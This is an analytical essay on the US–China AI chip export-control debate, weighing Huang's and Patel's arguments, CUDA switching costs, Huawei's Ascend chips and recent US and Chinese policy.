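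He also argued that money Nvidia does not earn in China goes to its rivals. He said that forcing Nvidia out "accelerated their chip industry" and pushed Chinese developers to focus on Chinese chips, and he cited Huawei's record year and the several Chinese chip companies that had gone public as evidence. He did not want to sell China everything, though, and said American laboratories should get the newest chips first and in the largest numbers.

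Lutnick made the first half of this argument more bluntly in his remark about addiction. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the second half in 2025, arguing that leaving the Chinese market to Huawei would give the company the scale to compete abroad.

Huang estimated in 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion a year to Nvidia, and the American government was to take a share of the sales. Huang has since become more careful in public. He resigned in November 2026 after allegations about his private life, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. In written testimony to the Senate on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He did not ask for permission to sell to China, and he promised that Nvidia would comply with whatever policy the government chose.

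Huawei can already sell every advanced chip it makes, and Kok and colleagues report that SMIC, which manufactures them, is running at 98% of capacity. If American chipmakers left China, the extra demand for Huawei's Ascend chips therefore could not increase their supply much this year. It could raise their price and persuade investors to pay for new factories, but those take years to build. Huang's argument that leaving China funds Huawei is stronger over a decade than over the next two or three years, the period that worries his critics most.

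### The argument against selling

Patel put the opposing case to Huang as a devil's advocate, saying he had not made up his own mind. He argued that computing power is the bottleneck for Chinese laboratories, as their own founders say, so every additional chip helps them train a better model or run more copies of it. His example was Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic kept the model from the public at first and let American companies use it to fix their systems. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, he said, China would have had that head start.

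Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports export controls. Patel quoted him comparing chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and buys chips in a market where supply is short, so it would gain commercially from the restrictions it recommends on security grounds. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the sales Huang defends, and neither company's interest makes its argument wrong.

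Congress has moved towards this side. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Hendrix (2026) quotes Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, on chips that reach China: "that door must be slammed shut." Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising profits at the expense of national security. She also said she had never met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI, which suggests that senators face little political risk in taking a hard line.

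Huang replied to Patel that Mythos had needed only a fairly ordinary amount of computing power, and that China already has that much. He also argued that cheap energy makes up for older chips, because a company with plenty of electricity can run more of them. When Patel asked how many AI chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "millions," which is hard to reconcile with published estimates of Huawei's output.

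Chinese companies' statements to investors since then support Patel. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that "it sets everyone back in China" and that the next generation of the company's model could take longer. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its plans for data centres. Kok and colleagues add that DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. Prices also reflect the shortage. AsiaOne reports that in late October unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times as much as a year earlier.

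Opponents of selling also expect the Chinese government to support domestic chips whatever the United States does. It began investing heavily in semiconductors in 2014, eight years before the controls. More recently, Chinese officials kept out the H200 after the United States had agreed to allow its sale. Huang would answer that the controls hardened Chinese policy. He is partly right about the timing, because China discouraged purchases of American chips most strongly after the H20 ban of April 2025.

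### Cars, phones and processors

Patel compared Nvidia with Tesla and Apple to argue that if the Chinese government will replace Nvidia anyway, selling chips now only gives Chinese companies a good product until they have their own. Huang rejected the comparison, arguing that computing platforms are harder to replace than cars.

His objection works for Tesla but less well for Apple, because phones are also computing platforms that depend on software. Huawei's phones are a closer parallel to the chip dispute. In May 2019 American restrictions cut Huawei off from the Google apps and services that its Android phones relied on. It built its own operating system, HarmonyOS, and by late 2024 was selling phones that could no longer run Android apps directly. Chinese developers rewrote their apps, and Huawei again became one of the best-selling brands in China. Abroad, where customers wanted Google's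 apps, its phone sales collapsed and never fully recovered.

This case partly supports both men. A large home market and a determined company were enough to replace a hard-to-leave platform inside China, which is consistent with Patel's argument, but the old platform kept its users everywhere else. If AI chips follow the same pattern, Nvidia could lose China and still keep most other countries, which is a better outcome for the United States than the one Huang fears.

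Companies can also switch away from x86 and Arm, the processor families Huang cites as examples of sticky platforms. Apple began moving its Macs from Intel's x86 processors to its own Arm designs in 2020 and finished in about three years, supplying software that translated old programs. It could do this because it controls both the computer and the operating system. The Chinese government does not have that control over Chinese AI companies' code, but it controls which chips they can import.

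### High costs in one place, low costs in another

Almost every argument in this dispute depends on how much it costs to switch platforms, and the people making these arguments do not always assume the same cost.

| Speaker | Claim | What it assumes about switching |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Chinese developers would stay on CUDA if Nvidia could sell to them | Expensive |
| Huang | Without Nvidia, China will do well on its own chips | Affordable, at least under pressure |
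| Huang | Models tuned for Huawei will draw other countries away from American chips | Cheap for buyers who use CUDA, or few of them do |
| Lutnick | Selling chips makes Chinese developers addicted | Expensive |
| Patel | Chinese companies could leave Nvidia later, as American laboratories have | Affordable |
| Patel | Nvidia's engineers could make Chinese models run well on its chips | Affordable |

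Patel noticed the tension between Huang's first two claims and asked how China could do the same things without Nvidia's chips if those chips are good enough to beat Huawei's. Huang replied that, without a better choice, "you'll take the only choice you have." This answer is reasonable, because a company may refuse to pay $5 million to leave a platform it likes but pay it at once when the platform is no longer for sale.

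A forced switch can also outlast the ban that caused it. Suppose Nvidia's chips are worth $3 million more to a company than Huawei's, and switching platforms costs $5 million either way. Once the company has moved to Huawei and thrown away its CUDA code, it will return only if Nvidia charges at least $2 million less than Huawei. Nvidia could therefore be allowed to sell again and still not win back its customers, which is the best reason to take Huang's warning seriously.

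So far, Chinese companies have kept the ability to return to American chips. DeepSeek's production software runs on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. Overseas data centres, which mostly provide American chips, have supplied about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms, according to Wang. The large orders for Nvidia's weaker cards also suggest that these companies could return to CUDA with little difficulty.

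Huang's third claim is harder to reconcile with the first. If CUDA is hard enough to leave that it keeps Chinese developers on Nvidia chips, it should also keep companies in India or the Gulf that already use it, even if a new Chinese model runs best on another chip. His claim could still apply to buyers with no CUDA code, who might choose whichever chip runs a popular model without modification. But that group is smaller than "the rest of the world," and Nvidia has so far supported the leading Chinese models within hours or days of their release.

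Patel assumes throughout that leaving CUDA costs fairly little, which makes his position more consistent but also means it holds only for a time. On this assumption, controls can work only by limiting the number of good chips China has. He spoke of "these few critical years" during which Chinese factories would remain behind. Once they catch up, the controls will have little effect.

American policy contains a similar tension. The Commerce Department's export control bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) that the government promotes the worldwide use of American technology while protecting national security. In July 2025 the department's head wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on that technology, but the November 2026 rule makes it harder for them to rent it. The department can defend both decisions, since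 the H20 was a weak chip and the rented ones were not, but it cannot count on Chinese developers staying dependent on American technology while also cutting off their supply.

### Chinese software before and after the controls

Huawei started building an alternative to CUDA well before October 2022. In 2019, the year the United States put it on a trade blacklist, Huawei launched the Ascend 910 chip and its own software framework, MindSpore. In 2021 it trained PanGu-α, a language model with up to 200 billion weights, on 2,048 Ascend chips. Baidu also had its own framework and chips by then. But most Chinese AI companies could still buy Nvidia's best products, so they had little reason to use Huawei's or Baidu's.

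The first export controls had less effect than one might expect because Nvidia could still sell weakened chips to China. In 2024, one of these chips, the H20, outsold Huawei's AI chips by about five to one. These sales are some evidence of software lock-in, since Huawei's Ascend 910B had at least twice the H20's peak compute. But the H20's memory was about two and a half times as fast, which made it better for serving models, and Huawei could not make many more chips, so the evidence is weaker than the compute gap alone suggests.

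The pace changed in August 2025, when Huawei announced that it would open CANN and DeepSeek chose a number format for upcoming Chinese chips. Huawei's engineers did most of the work on Ascend software before the export controls, but DeepSeek, Huawei's most demanding customer, now does a large share. According to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), Huawei wants its chips to be able to run every AI model.

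### Three causes of the move to Ascend

The American controls, Chinese purchasing policy and better software all pushed developers towards Ascend, and their timing helps to separate them.

For most of the period from October 2022 to April 2025, Nvidia could still sell Chinese companies a reasonable substitute for the restricted chips, and while it could, the controls on their own led few of them to switch suppliers. But the controls did show that the supply could stop at any time. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China's main lesson was not to depend on the goodwill of American business leaders. The April 2025 ban on the H20 showed Chinese companies that they could not depend on the American government's goodwill either.

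Since August 2025, Chinese policy has often restricted sales more tightly than American policy. The United States was willing to license first the H20 and then the H200, but Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 and limited those of the H200. Chinese companies' requests for H200s and the prices on the unofficial market suggest that many wanted to go back to Nvidia, and that the American ban was not the only obstacle.

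Better tools came last, largely because of the other two causes. DeepSeek would have had less reason to write Ascend kernels if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted. The tools now matter in their own right because they let other companies use Ascend without repeating that work. But they do not make the chip faster, and they have been more useful for serving models than for training them.

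Measuring the effect of the tools alone would require a period in which Chinese companies could freely buy both Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips, and there has been none since the controls began. The record shows at most that CUDA did not prevent a move away from it once both governments were pushing in that direction, and that the move took more than three years even with the support of Huawei's chips, SMIC's factories and a very large home market. The United States did slow Chinese AI companies down, but mainly by leaving them short of chips.

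Training is still the work Chinese companies most want to do on Nvidia chips, and the November rule directly affects it. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that the computing power Chinese companies could rent abroad would grow from the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Huawei's planned output for 2026 is equivalent to about 630,000 H100s by peak compute. Kok and colleagues report that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most exposed, because they would have to rent from larger Chinese rivals. Bankers have already paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.
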